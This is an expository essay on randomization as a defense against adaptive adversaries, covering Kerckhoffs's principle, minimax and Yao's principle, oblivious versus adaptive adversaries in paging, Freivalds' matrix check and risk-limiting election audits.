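# Randomization as a defense against adaptive adversaries, and its limits

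## What does it mean to defend a system by being unpredictable?

Randomization, in security, means leaving some detail of a defense to chance, so that an attacker who knows how the defense works still cannot predict what it will do on a given occasion. Many fields use it. An operating system loads a program at a random address in memory so that an attacker cannot aim at a fixed location. A hash table, which most software uses to look up records quickly, assigns records to slots by a partly random rule, so that nobody can prepare in advance many records that all land in the same slot. Statistical agencies add random noise to the figures they publish to protect the privacy of the people they describe. Machine-learning researchers have added noise to neural networks in the hope of making them harder to fool with inputs designed for that purpose. Police and tax authorities pick at random whom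 to inspect.

In each case the attacker lacks one fact, such as the memory address, the filing rule, or the day the inspector comes. The attacker can either discover that fact or find an approach that works often enough without it. How well a random defense works depends on how hard each of these is.

### Faults and attackers

Protection against accidents often does nothing against attackers, because an attacker looks for the weak point, which a random fault would hit only by chance.

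The physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, put numbers on the difference in 2000. They took a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links, deleted nodes from it, and tracked the average length of the shortest path between any two nodes that remained. Deleting 2.5% of the nodes at random left that average unchanged, although 2.5% is far above the 0.33% failure rate of real routers that they cite. Deleting the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. Most nodes on the map had only a few links, so a random deletion nearly always hit one that hardly mattered. In a model network whose nodes all had roughly the same number of links, random and targeted deletion did about equal damage, because there was no weak point to find. (The map is a quarter of a century old, so the figures describe the Internet of that time and not today's.)

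Checksums have the same trouble. A checksum is a short number computed from a file by a public rule, and if the file gets garbled in transit, the number no longer matches. But a person who alters the file on purpose can compute a new checksum to go with it. Song's specification of AES-CMAC contrasts checksums, which detect only accidental changes, with codes like AES-CMAC, which also detect deliberate ones. AES-CMAC can do this because it mixes a secret key into the computation, and the forger does not have that key.

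McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003) observed that fault-tolerance researchers treat faults as statistically independent random events, while security researchers treat them as dependent events caused by an intruder, and that one community can judge a system survivable when the other would not. The best way to spend a budget also depends on whether the threat is chance or an adversary. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited resource among sites in both cases in *Nature plays with dice*. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the priority sites where it has the most effect, but the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable, since the adversary will attack there.

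### Assume the attacker has read the manual

A deterministic defender always does the same thing in the same situation. An attacker with a complete description of such a defender can build a copy, try a million inputs against it, and then send the real defender only the one that worked. The real defender sees one successful attempt and none of the failures that might have raised an alarm.

Cryptographers long ago stopped relying on the attacker not having the description. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and devices, not the key, which is the short, changeable setting that the correspondents agree on. He reasoned that if many officers carry the apparatus,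 one could be lost in any engagement, even if nobody is disloyal. Security engineers now call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads it more broadly, as a rule that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because each secret is a potential source of breakage.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the principle into a mathematical assumption. He assumed that the enemy knows every possible encipherment and the probability that the sender picks each one, but not which one the sender picked. Shannon conceded that this might look unrealistic, but defended it as pessimistic and hence safe, and as realistic in the long run, since one must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. He also noted that if a cipher has only one possible key,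 that key has probability 1, so the enemy can read everything.

Shannon distinguished the *distribution*, the list of possible random values with their probabilities, from the *draw*, the particular value the defender ends up with. Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that the attacker knows the distribution, so any protection randomness gives has to come from the attacker's uncertainty about the draw.

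A defender who keeps a fixed rule secret can still be predictable without noticing. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced a system that used passenger profiles to choose whom to search more closely. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that this system was less secure than random searches and described how a terrorist cell could defeat it. A profile treats the same passenger much the same way every time, so a terrorist can take harmless trips to learn whether he is likely to be searched on the day of an attack, even if he has never seen the profile. If searches are random, his earlier trips don't help him predict whether he will be searched.

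### The guard and the two gates

The smallest example has one guard, two gates and one intruder. Each night the guard watches either the east gate or the west gate. The intruder tries one gate and gets in if the guard is at the other, but is caught otherwise. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, we assume the intruder knows the guard's habits.

If the guard always watches the east gate, the intruder takes the west gate and always gets in. Watching the east gate on even dates and the west gate on odd ones doesn't help, because the intruder can tell from the date which gate is unguarded. Any rule that fixes her position in advance, however elaborate, fails in the same way, since the intruder knows the rule and can work out where she will be.

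Now the guard flips a fair coin at dusk to choose between the east and west gates. The intruder knows she does this, but whichever gate he picks, she is there with probability 1/2. He can't improve his odds by planning more cleverly or by flipping a coin of his own. She used to lose every time and now wins half the time, without hiring anyone or hiding her method.

A fair coin is also the best she can do. If she watches the east gate with probability *a*, the intruder gets in at the east gate with probability 1 − *a* and at the west gate with probability *a*, and he takes whichever is larger. That larger number is never below 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when *a* = 1/2. (John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this kind of result to every finite game between two directly opposed players.)

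When the gates are not equally valuable, the guard should not split her nights evenly between them. Suppose the east gate is worth 3 to the intruder and the west gate 1. If she chooses by a fair coin, he always goes east and gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 on average. If she watches the east gate three nights in four, he averages 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 there and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 at the west gate, so his best option is worth half as much. She still has to leave the east gate unwatched one night in four, because if she watched it every night, he could always enter by the west gate and gain 1. Los Angeles airport used a larger version of this method. *Security from chaos* (2008) reports that software from a University of Southern California project, sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, helped randomize vehicle checkpoints and canine searches there, using police data on possible targets and their relative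 importance.

Everything so far depends on the intruder choosing his gate without seeing the guard. If he can see which gate is guarded before he chooses, he gets in every night, even if the guard picks the gate by tossing a coin.

### Who sees what, and when

The general word for one of the intruder's attempts is a *query*: one interaction in which the attacker submits an input and may observe the result. Computer scientists then sort attackers by what they can learn between queries. An *oblivious adversary* has to fix all inputs before the defender's draw, or at least without learning anything about it. An *adaptive adversary* chooses each input after seeing the defender's earlier outputs. (Theorists grade adaptive adversaries further, by exactly how much each one sees.)

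Suppose a guard flips a coin to choose which of two gates to watch. An intruder who chooses in advance which gate he will try on each of the next thirty nights is oblivious. One who decides each evening, based on what happened on earlier nights, is adaptive. If the guard flips a new coin every night, the adaptive intruder has no advantage over the oblivious one, even if she announces each result the next morning, because past flips carry no information about tonight's. If she flips once and stays at the same gate all month, he learns which gate it is on the first night and gets in on the other twenty-nine. Visible output therefore hurts the defender when it depends on randomness still in use.

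The gate game has a version in computer memory. A cache is a small, fast store that holds copies of data from a slower one. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) uses the example of a cache with room for only one of two pages. When someone requests the missing page, the computer fetches it and then picks at random which page to keep. An adversary who can see the outcome requests the missing page every time and so forces a slow fetch on every round. An oblivious adversary cannot tell which page is in the cache, so the chance that all of *n* requests miss is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten requests.

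Some attackers don't predict a random draw but request new ones until they get a result they want. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes this for a search tree, a branching structure for finding items, in which each item gets a random priority that decides its place. With independent priorities, the tree stays shallow, and a search takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of items. An adversary who can see the priorities inserts the items in order, deleting and reinserting each one until its priority is lower than those of all the smaller items. Each priority is still drawn properly, but the adversary keeps only those that turn the tree into one long chain, in which a search may have to pass through every item.

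An algorithm can create the same exposure through the output it is meant to publish. *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch* (2026) studies an algorithm that condenses a stream of data into a small set of representative points. Each published set is the algorithm's entire internal state, so it gives whoever supplies the next data a record of the earlier coin flips.

### How hard is the draw to guess?

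*Entropy* measures unpredictability in bits. A draw has *b* bits of entropy if it is one of 2ᵇ equally likely values. The guard's coin has 1 bit, a draw from 1,024 equally likely values has 10, and a draw from about a million has about 20. Every extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Shannon's more general formula adds up *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all values, where *p* is the probability of each value. When the values are equally likely, this sum is the base-2 logarithm of their number.

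When the values are not equally likely, that total can overstate the protection. For example, a system might use the factory setting half the time and otherwise pick evenly among 2²⁰ alternatives. Shannon's formula averages over all the values and gives this 11 bits, as much as an even choice among 2,048 values. Yet an attacker who tries the factory setting first succeeds half the time. For security, the probability of the most likely value matters most, and by that standard the system has 1 bit, the same as a coin flip.

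Entropy says how likely one guess is to succeed. Attackers seldom stop at one. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then it fails with probability 1 − *p*, all of *q* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*q*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*q*

If *p* = 1/1000 and *q* = 1000, the attacker is not certain to succeed. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at 693 tries and reaches about 95% at 3,000.

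| Tries (*q*) | Chance of at least one success when *p* = 1/1000 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The formula assumes a new random draw for each attempt. If the draw stays fixed and the attacker can eliminate wrong guesses, he is somewhat more likely to succeed.

Whether a given *p* is small therefore depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what happens to him when one fails. Twenty bits give about a million possibilities, which take twelve days to try at one guess per second but under twenty minutes at a thousand per second. The guard at the gates has only one bit, so an intruder who could keep trying for ten nights would get in at least once with probability 99.9%. Her coin flip still helps because an intruder who picks the wrong gate gets caught and does not come back the next night. A program that crashes on a wrong guess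 and restarts a moment later lets the attacker try again.

### A guarantee or a price

A *guarantee* is a proven bound on the success of every attacker within stated limits, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. The coin-flipping guard has a guarantee that no intruder who must choose a gate without seeing her gets in with probability above 1/2. The proof covers all such intruders because it does not depend on how they choose. The *sampling cost* of a defense is the number of tries or samples an attacker needs to overcome the randomness, such as a thousand tries for a 63% chance of success.

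If a system locks permanently after ten tries, and no single try can succeed with probability above 1/1000, then the 1.0% in the table is a guarantee. This requires enforcing the ten-try limit and proving the 1/1000 bound for every possible try, including ones cleverer than guessing. Without that proof, estimates of how many tries an attacker needs cover only the attacks that people have found so far, and the next attack may need fewer.

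Shannon's example shows how much less work an attack can take than trying every key. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a random key. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶ or 88 bits, which is far too many to try. But Shannon calculated that once the enemy has intercepted about 50 letters of English, there is usually only one plausible message left, and people solve such ciphers for fun by noticing which letters are common. The 88 bits measure the work of trying every key, which solvers don't do. With only 15 letters, many messages remain plausible, so the same key is safer when the enemy has seen less.

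Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the case where intercepting an encrypted message leaves the probabilities the enemy assigns to the possible messages unchanged, so even unlimited time and manpower don't help. This guarantee is possible, but it requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. He treated "practical secrecy" separately, as a question of how much work it takes to break a cipher, because that can differ enormously between two ciphers with the same number of keys.

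People are bad at estimating this work when the opponent is clever. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, examines the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify one another, many of them only a few lines long. Disastrous flaws went unnoticed for twelve years in one well-known design and seventeen in another. Anderson and Needham compare designing these exchanges to programming a computer under the devil's control, where one can check for all the familiar mistakes and still meet a new one.

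A defense that only makes an attack take more work can still be useful. In Kerckhoffs's day, some authorities held that a field cipher needed to resist for only three or four hours, because orders soon go out of date, and that being able to change the key at will would take care of the remaining risk. Kerckhoffs found this argument plausible at first but ultimately wrong. A besieged commander's message to the army coming to relieve him stays sensitive for more than a few hours. An enemy who deciphers one message can also immediately read every other message in the same key, so he has to do the work only once. Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but warned against relying on anyone to do it amid the mishaps of a long campaign.

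## Why does it matter whether the attacker acts before or after the random draw?

Moving second is an advantage in most contests. A rock-paper-scissors player who has to reveal her move first will lose every round to an attentive opponent. If she instead chooses at random, playing each move with probability 1/3, an opponent who knows the probabilities but not her choice will only break even on average.

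Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 explains why this works. In every finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who announces the best possible distribution and lets the opponent respond does as well, on average, as if the opponent had gone first. *Minimax via No Regret I* (Wu, Li and Man, 2025) states the condition that the player who moves second must not observe the outcome of the first player's random draw.

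*Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem* (Roth, 2017) illustrates the theorem with a small game. Max picks a row, Min picks a column, and Min pays Max the number where they cross.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

If Max has to name a row first, he names Top, Min answers Right, and he loses 1. If Min has to name a column first, she names Right, Max answers Bottom, and he wins 1. Suppose instead that Max announces only that he will play Top with probability *p*. His expected payoff is 5*p* − 2 if Min plays Left and 1 − 2*p* if she plays Right. She will choose whichever is smaller, so he does best by making them equal at *p* = 3/7, which gives him an expected 1/7. If Min announces her probabilities first, her best choice is to play Left with probability 2/7, and Max again expects 1/7, so the order no longer matters.

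Now suppose Min sees which row came up before she chooses. She answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left, and Max's 3/7 mixture loses 11/7 on average. He would do better to play Top every time and lose 1. No mixture can beat that, because an average of −1 and −2 can't be above −1.

Roth proves the minimax theorem by imagining that Min and Max play the game for many rounds. In each round Min commits to a distribution and Max plays his best reply, so he earns at least what he can guarantee by moving second. Between rounds, Min updates her distribution with a learning rule that keeps her average loss at most slightly above that of the best single column against Max's actual plays, and the excess shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. That column's average loss is no more than Max can guarantee by moving first. Max's average payoff is therefore at least his second-mover guarantee and at most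 his first-mover guarantee plus a vanishing term, so moving second gives him no advantage.

The condition that the game is finite matters here. If two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, a player who announces a distribution almost always loses, because the opponent can name a number bigger than nearly everything in it.

### Finding a 1 among eight cells

The same reasoning applies to computer programs. Suppose four cells of an eight-cell array hold a 1 and the other four hold a 0. A program has to find a 1, and we count how many cells it looks at, or probes. The attacker knows the program and arranges the array to make it slow.

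A deterministic program reads only 0s until it finishes, so it always probes the cells in the same order, however complex its rules are. The attacker runs a copy, records the first four cells it probes, and puts the 0s there, so the program needs five probes.

Now let the program probe the cells in a random order. It makes a second probe only if the first found a 0, which has probability 4/8. It makes a third only if the first two both found 0s, with probability 4/8 × 3/7 = 3/14, and so on. The average number of probes is

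1 + 1/2 + 3/14 + 1/14 + 1/70 = 1.8

This holds for every arrangement the attacker might choose. The program still needs five probes in one search out of 70, but the attacker can't make that happen. The gain is much larger in a bigger array. With a million cells, half of them 1s, the deterministic program can need 500,001 probes, while the random one averages just under 2.

It seems hard to rule out a cleverer random search that averages less than 1.8, since there are endlessly many ways to use random numbers. In 1977, Andrew Yao's paper *Probabilistic Computations* gave a general way to rule out such improvements.

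### Yao's principle

Yao treated a randomized program as a random choice among deterministic ones, since fixing the results of all its coin tosses in advance leaves a deterministic program. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a blog post on the result, presents this as a game in which Alice picks a deterministic algorithm, Ian picks an input, and Alice pays Ian according to the resources the algorithm uses on that input. A randomized algorithm is then a mixed strategy for Alice, and a distribution over inputs is a mixed strategy for Ian. By the minimax theorem, the best expected result Alice can guarantee against the worst input equals the best expected result a deterministic algorithm can achieve against the worst distribution of inputs.

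Proving that no randomized algorithm can do well requires only half of this equality, and that half has a short proof. Let *R* be any randomized algorithm and *D* any distribution over inputs.

1. The average cost of *R* on its worst input is at least its average cost when *D* supplies the input, because a maximum is at least as large as an average.
2. That second figure is an average over both the coin tosses and the inputs. Averaging over the inputs first gives, for each outcome of the coin tosses, the average cost of one deterministic algorithm on *D*.
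3. An average over deterministic algorithms is at least the cost of the best of them.

So every randomized algorithm has some input on which its expected performance is no better than the best deterministic algorithm's average performance on *D*. The person proving the bound can therefore choose *D* and analyze only deterministic algorithms.

For the array, let *D* be the uniform distribution over the 70 ways of placing four 1s in eight cells. A deterministic program probes in a fixed order, and looking at the same cell twice only wastes a probe. Since the placement is random, every order without repeats does equally well, and the sum above again gives an average of 1.8 probes. By Yao's principle, no randomized search can guarantee an average below 1.8, so probing in random order is the best possible.

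The lecture notes *Lower Bounds for Randomized Alg* apply the same argument to *n* boxes, one of which hides a banknote. A deterministic search can need *n* probes, while opening the boxes in random order takes (*n* + 1)/2 on average. No search can guarantee a lower average, because none can beat (*n* + 1)/2 when the banknote is hidden at random. With eight boxes, the two figures are 8 and 4.5 probes, so randomness reduces the number of probes by less than a factor of two when there is only one item to find.

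The worst distribution isn't always so easy to find. The notes also treat game trees, where a program reads outcomes at the bottom of a tree of possible moves to work out whether the player to move can win. With two moves at each turn and ten turns there are 1,024 outcomes, and an attacker can make a deterministic program read them all. A program that examines the two moves in random order can stop as soon as one of them leaves the opponent in a lost position, and it reads at most 243 outcomes on average. Yao's principle, applied to a distribution in which each position is won or lost independently, gives a lower bound of about 123. The notes suggest that a distribution with dependence between positions would give a higher bound.

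If a program may sometimes answer wrongly, the hard distribution of inputs depends on how much error is allowed, as Ben-David and Blais (2020) point out in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*. A distribution that is as hard as possible for a program that must usually be right may be trivial for one that only has to do slightly better than guessing. But Ben-David and Blais prove that for functions with a yes-or-no answer, under many common measures of complexity, some single distribution is hard at every error level.

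### An adversary who fills in the cells late

All of this assumes that the attacker fills the array before the program draws its random numbers. If he can instead decide what each cell contains after the program chooses it, he can put a 0 in each of the first four cells the program looks at, so the remaining four must hold the 1s. Every search then needs five probes, even if the program chooses cells at random.

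*Adversary Arguments* (Erickson, 2009) compares this to three-card monte, a street swindle in which a tourist bets on which of three cards is the queen. The dealer has hidden the queen up his sleeve, so every card the tourist picks turns out to be black. If the tourist gives up, the dealer slips the queen under one of the other cards and "reveals" it. As long as he never shows all the black cards at once, the tourist can't prove that the queen wasn't there from the start. Similarly, a program can't distinguish an adversary who acts after the random draw from an honest user with an unlucky array.

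An adversary who waits until after the random draw can raise the random program's average from 1.8 probes to 5. Waiting doesn't help him against a deterministic program, because he can force five probes without it.

In an intermediate case, the adversary watches each probe and can rearrange the cells the program has not yet looked at, but only before the program draws the next one. After two 0s, for example, six cells are left and four of them hold 1s, so the next probe succeeds with probability 4/6 wherever he has put them. The average stays at 1.8 probes because, as with the guard who flips a new coin every night, past draws don't help the adversary predict the next one. If the program fixes its whole random order at the start and he can read it, he can again force five probes.

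### Three kinds of adversary

An online algorithm handles requests one at a time, without knowing what will come next. Computer scientists judge it by comparing its cost with the cost of serving the same requests with perfect hindsight. An algorithm is *c*-competitive if its average cost is always at most *c* times the hindsight cost plus a fixed constant.

The standard example is paging, the problem of choosing which page to drop from a full cache of *K* pages. The goal is to minimize page faults, which are requests for pages not in the cache. If all requests are known in advance, the best policy is to drop the page whose next request is furthest in the future.

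If there are *K* + 1 pages in total and the cache holds *K*, exactly one page is always missing. An attacker who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out which page that is and request it every time, so every request is a fault. The hindsight policy drops the page that will go longest without a request, so every other page in its cache is requested before the missing one, and it faults at most once in *K* requests. The ratio is therefore at least *K* for any deterministic algorithm. LRU, which drops the page that has gone unused longest, achieves *K*, so no deterministic algorithm can improve on it.

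Fiat, Karp and colleagues (1991), in *Competitive Paging Algorithms*, showed how much randomness can improve on this. Their marking algorithm marks each page when someone requests it. On a fault, it drops a random unmarked page, first erasing all the marks if every page in the cache has one. Its ratio is at most 2*H*ₖ, where *H*ₖ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*, which is roughly the natural logarithm of *K*. Later algorithms reached *H*ₖ, which lowers the ratio for a cache of 100 pages from 100 to about 5.2.

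Yao's principle shows that no randomized algorithm can achieve a better ratio than *H*ₖ. Suppose each request is drawn uniformly at random from *K* + 1 pages. Any online algorithm then faults on one request in *K* + 1 on average. The hindsight policy can split the sequence into stretches in which only *K* different pages appear and fault once per stretch. The average stretch is (*K* + 1)*H*ₖ requests long, so the online algorithm averages *H*ₖ faults for each fault of the hindsight policy.

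The figure of 5.2 holds only if the attacker can't see which pages the algorithm drops. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes three adversaries. They differ in what they see and in how they would have served the requests themselves, which matters because the ratio compares the algorithm's cost with the adversary's. (This Ben-David is not the one who wrote with Blais.)

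| Adversary | How he chooses requests | How he serves them himself | Best possible paging ratio, *K* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oblivious | All in advance, knowing only the algorithm's description | With perfect hindsight | about 5.2 |
| Adaptive online | One at a time, after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers | At once, before seeing the algorithm's answer | 100 |
| Adaptive offline | One at a time, after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers | With perfect hindsight, at the end | 100 |

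The figure for the adaptive online adversary is 100 even though he has no hindsight. He can again use *K* + 1 pages and request the missing one each time, so the algorithm faults on every request. To serve the requests himself, he imagines *K* caches, each lacking a different page and all holding the page that the algorithm lacks. When the algorithm drops a page and he requests it, exactly one of his caches lacks it. That cache fetches the page and drops the one he requested just before, so the *K* caches again lack *K* different pages. Each request therefore causes one fault across all *K* caches. If he picks one of them at random at the start and uses only that one, he averages 1/*K* of a fault per request.

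### What randomness can still do against an adaptive adversary

The common claim that randomness is useless against an adaptive adversary is true of the adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues proved (Theorem 2.1) that if some randomized algorithm is *c*-competitive against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic algorithm is *c*-competitive too.

The proof treats the requests and answers as moves in a board game. The requester wins if the total cost of the answers at any point exceeds what the ratio *c* allows. If the requester had a strategy that forced a win within a fixed number of moves against any answers, it would beat every deterministic algorithm. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones, so the strategy would also beat every randomized algorithm on average. Therefore, if a *c*-competitive randomized algorithm exists, the requester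 has no such strategy.

In that case the answerer can always avoid losing. From any position where the requester can't force a win, every request must have an answer that leads to another such position, because otherwise the requester could force a win by making that request. (This step requires a finite number of possible answers.) Always giving such an answer is a deterministic algorithm, and it never exceeds the ratio.

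The proof shows that this algorithm exists but does not construct it. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game from Deng and Mahajan that a program making random choices can play perfectly, but for which no deterministic program achieves any fixed ratio. But for many ordinary problems, including paging with a finite number of pages, Ben-David and colleagues show how to build a deterministic algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the guaranteed ratio.

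The argument does not carry over to the adaptive online adversary, who must answer each request before he sees the algorithm's answer, so randomization can still help against him. Theorem 2.2 limits how much. If an algorithm *G* is *c*-competitive against adaptive online adversaries, and some algorithm *H* is *d*-competitive against oblivious ones, then *G* is at worst *c* × *d*-competitive against adaptive offline adversaries. To see why, let an adaptive adversary serve his own requests by running *H*. Then *G* costs at most *c* times as much as *H*, and *H* costs at most *d* times as much as the best solution in hindsight.

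Theorem 2.1 then gives a deterministic algorithm with ratio *c* × *d*. *G* does no worse against an oblivious adversary than against an adaptive online one, so we can take *d* to be at most *c*. A randomized algorithm with ratio *c* against adaptive online adversaries therefore implies a deterministic one with ratio at most *c*². For example, if the best deterministic ratio is 100, randomization can reduce it to 10 at best against these adversaries.

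Ben-David and colleagues also constructed a game that comes arbitrarily close to this limit. In a version with round numbers, a very large set of lockers is arranged in pairs. Each player picks a locker, and then the adversary names one. A player pays 1 if the adversary names the locker he picked, about 100 if it names that locker's partner, and about 10 otherwise.

A deterministic algorithm's choice of locker is predictable, so the adversary can name that locker's partner and pick the partner for himself. The algorithm then pays 100 and the adversary pays 1. If the algorithm picks at random, an oblivious adversary almost certainly names an unrelated locker, so the algorithm pays 10 and the adversary pays 1. An adaptive online adversary sees the algorithm's locker before he names one, so he can still make the algorithm pay 100. But he had to pick his own locker earlier, without knowing which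 one he would name, so he almost always pays 10 and the ratio is 10. An adaptive offline adversary picks his own locker after naming the partner, so he pays 1 and the ratio is 100 again.

For many problems, randomization helps against an adaptive adversary much less than the limit allows. For paging with *K* = 100, Theorem 2.2 does not rule out a ratio as low as about 19 against an adaptive online adversary, but the argument with the *K* imaginary caches shows that the best possible ratio is 100, which LRU achieves without randomness. Albers (2003), in *Online algorithms*, reports the same pattern for reordering a list as people look up items in it. The best deterministic ratio is 2, and randomized methods achieve 1.6 against an oblivious adversary, but none can beat 2 against an adaptive one.

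Random choices can even make an algorithm perform worse. A paging algorithm that drops a page uniformly at random has a ratio of *K* against adaptive online adversaries, the same as LRU. Against an adaptive offline adversary, LRU's ratio is still *K*, but the random algorithm's rises to *K* × *H*ₖ, or about 519 for a cache of 100 pages.

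## Must the random numbers be kept secret?

An oblivious adversary has to fix his inputs without knowing the defender's random draw, but it does no harm if he learns it later. For example, if a guard chooses between two gates at random, an intruder who has already committed to a gate can't make use of learning where the guard is. Some defenses need the draw to stay secret for much longer, and a few don't need it to be secret at all.

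### Keys

A cryptographic key has to stay secret for as long as anyone relies on it. If the defender picks a key of *b* bits uniformly at random, and the attacker learns only whether each guess is right, then the attacker finds the key within *q* guesses with probability at most *q*/2ᵇ.

Until the attacker guesses the key, every answer he gets is "wrong". These answers only rule out the values he has tried, so his plan amounts to a list of *q* values that he could write down before he starts. He succeeds only if the key is on the list, and since all 2ᵇ keys are equally likely, the probability of that is at most *q*/2ᵇ. The same bound holds if he chooses the list by flipping coins, because it holds for every list he could choose.

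A 16-bit key has 65,536 possible values, and an attacker who makes a thousand guesses a second can try them all in 66 seconds. It therefore needs a limit on guesses, and with a limit of ten the attacker's chance of finding the key is about 1 in 6,554. A 128-bit key needs no limit, because a machine that makes a trillion guesses a second for a year has only about one chance in ten billion billion of finding it.

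The bound fails as soon as the attacker learns anything more than "right" or "wrong". A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values. If a program compares a guess with the key byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, an attacker who can time it precisely learns how many bytes he got right. He can then find the bytes one at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Random memory layouts and hash seeds have the same weakness, because they too must stay secret while in use.

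### Checking someone else's arithmetic

Other random draws need to be secret only until the attacker has committed himself. The best-known example is a way to check matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and to get one entry of the product *AB*, you multiply each number in a row of *A* by the matching number in a column of *B* and add up the results. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the standard method takes a billion multiplications. Someone who pays a contractor to do this would like to check the answer without redoing the whole calculation.

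*Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gasieniec, 2016) credits Freivalds with a randomized solution in 1977. The customer fills a column *r* with 0s and 1s by tossing a fair coin for each entry. She multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*, where *C* is the contractor's answer. If *C* is correct, the two always agree. Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times (*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, 2017), so it takes 3 million multiplications of numbers instead of a billion.

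For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the contractor reports 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), the customer gets (41, 93) from *A* and *B* but (41, 94) from *C*, so she detects the error. If *r* is (1, 0), she gets (19, 43) both times and accepts the wrong answer, because the 0 removes the second column from the comparison. Two of the four possible values of *r* reveal the error.

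A wrong answer of any size passes a round with probability at most 1/2. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) gives a short version of the proof, which starts from the fact that multiplying a matrix by *r* adds up the columns where *r* has a 1. If *C* is wrong, it is wrong in at least one column, say the fifth. With the rest of *r* fixed, changing its fifth entry from 0 to 1 adds the fifth column of the true product to one side of the comparison and the fifth column of *C* to the other. Since these columns differ, the two sides can't agree both before and after the change. So at most one of the two values lets the error through, and each has probability 1/2.

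If each round draws its random numbers independently, a wrong answer survives *k* rounds with probability at most (1/2)^*k*, as *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) notes. Twenty rounds lower this bound to 1 in 1,048,576 and take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of computing the product directly. Drawing the entries of *r* from a larger set of numbers reduces the work further. *Maverick* (2026) uses the check on language-model computations that a user hands to someone else's machine. It works in a finite field, a set of numbers whose arithmetic wraps around to stay within the set. A wrong product then passes one round with probability at most one divided by the size of the field, so one round with a field of about a million elements gives about the same protection as twenty rounds with 0s and 1s.

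All this assumes that the contractor doesn't know *r* when he hands in *C*. If he knows that *r* is (1, 0), he can write anything he likes in the second column. If he knows it is (1, 1), he can add 1 to one entry and subtract 1 from the other entry in the same row. Running twenty rounds doesn't help if he knows the vectors for all of them. To pass, the errors in each row of a 1,000-column *C* must satisfy 20 equations in 1,000 unknowns. Such a system always has nonzero solutions, so his chance of passing with a wrong *C* rises from one in a million to certainty. The proof fails because it needs the fifth entry of *r* to be undecided when *C* is already fixed.

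A column known in advance is in effect a checksum without a secret key. Engineers use fixed checks on matrix products to catch hardware faults. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm* points out that one of these, the Huang–Abraham scheme, misses infinitely many error patterns even for two-by-two matrices. Chance faults may seldom produce those patterns, but a dishonest contractor could deliberately produce one.

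After the contractor has delivered *C*, the customer can publish *r* so that anyone who doubts her verdict can repeat the check. She must then draw a new *r* for the next job. Reusing an unpublished *r* isn't safe either, because the contractor can work it out from her verdicts. If she reuses a single column *r*, he can alter one column of his answer and see whether she accepts it. If she does, *r* has a 0 in that position, and he can falsify that column from then on. Since half the entries are 0s, he needs about two tries on average.

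### Dice after the votes are in

Election officials in several US states now follow the same order, committing first and drawing the random numbers afterward. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported results and enlarge the sample until the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest probability that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) caps it at 5% for statewide contests in audits that compare individual ballots with the machine's record of each one.

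Under the rule, by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county doing such a comparison must upload its file of machine records and its manifest, a list of where every batch of ballots is stored. With each file it sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, which would no longer match if someone changed the file. On the thirteenth day the Secretary of State holds a public meeting where members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a seed of at least 20 digits. A public formula turns the seed into a list of ballots to pull from storage.

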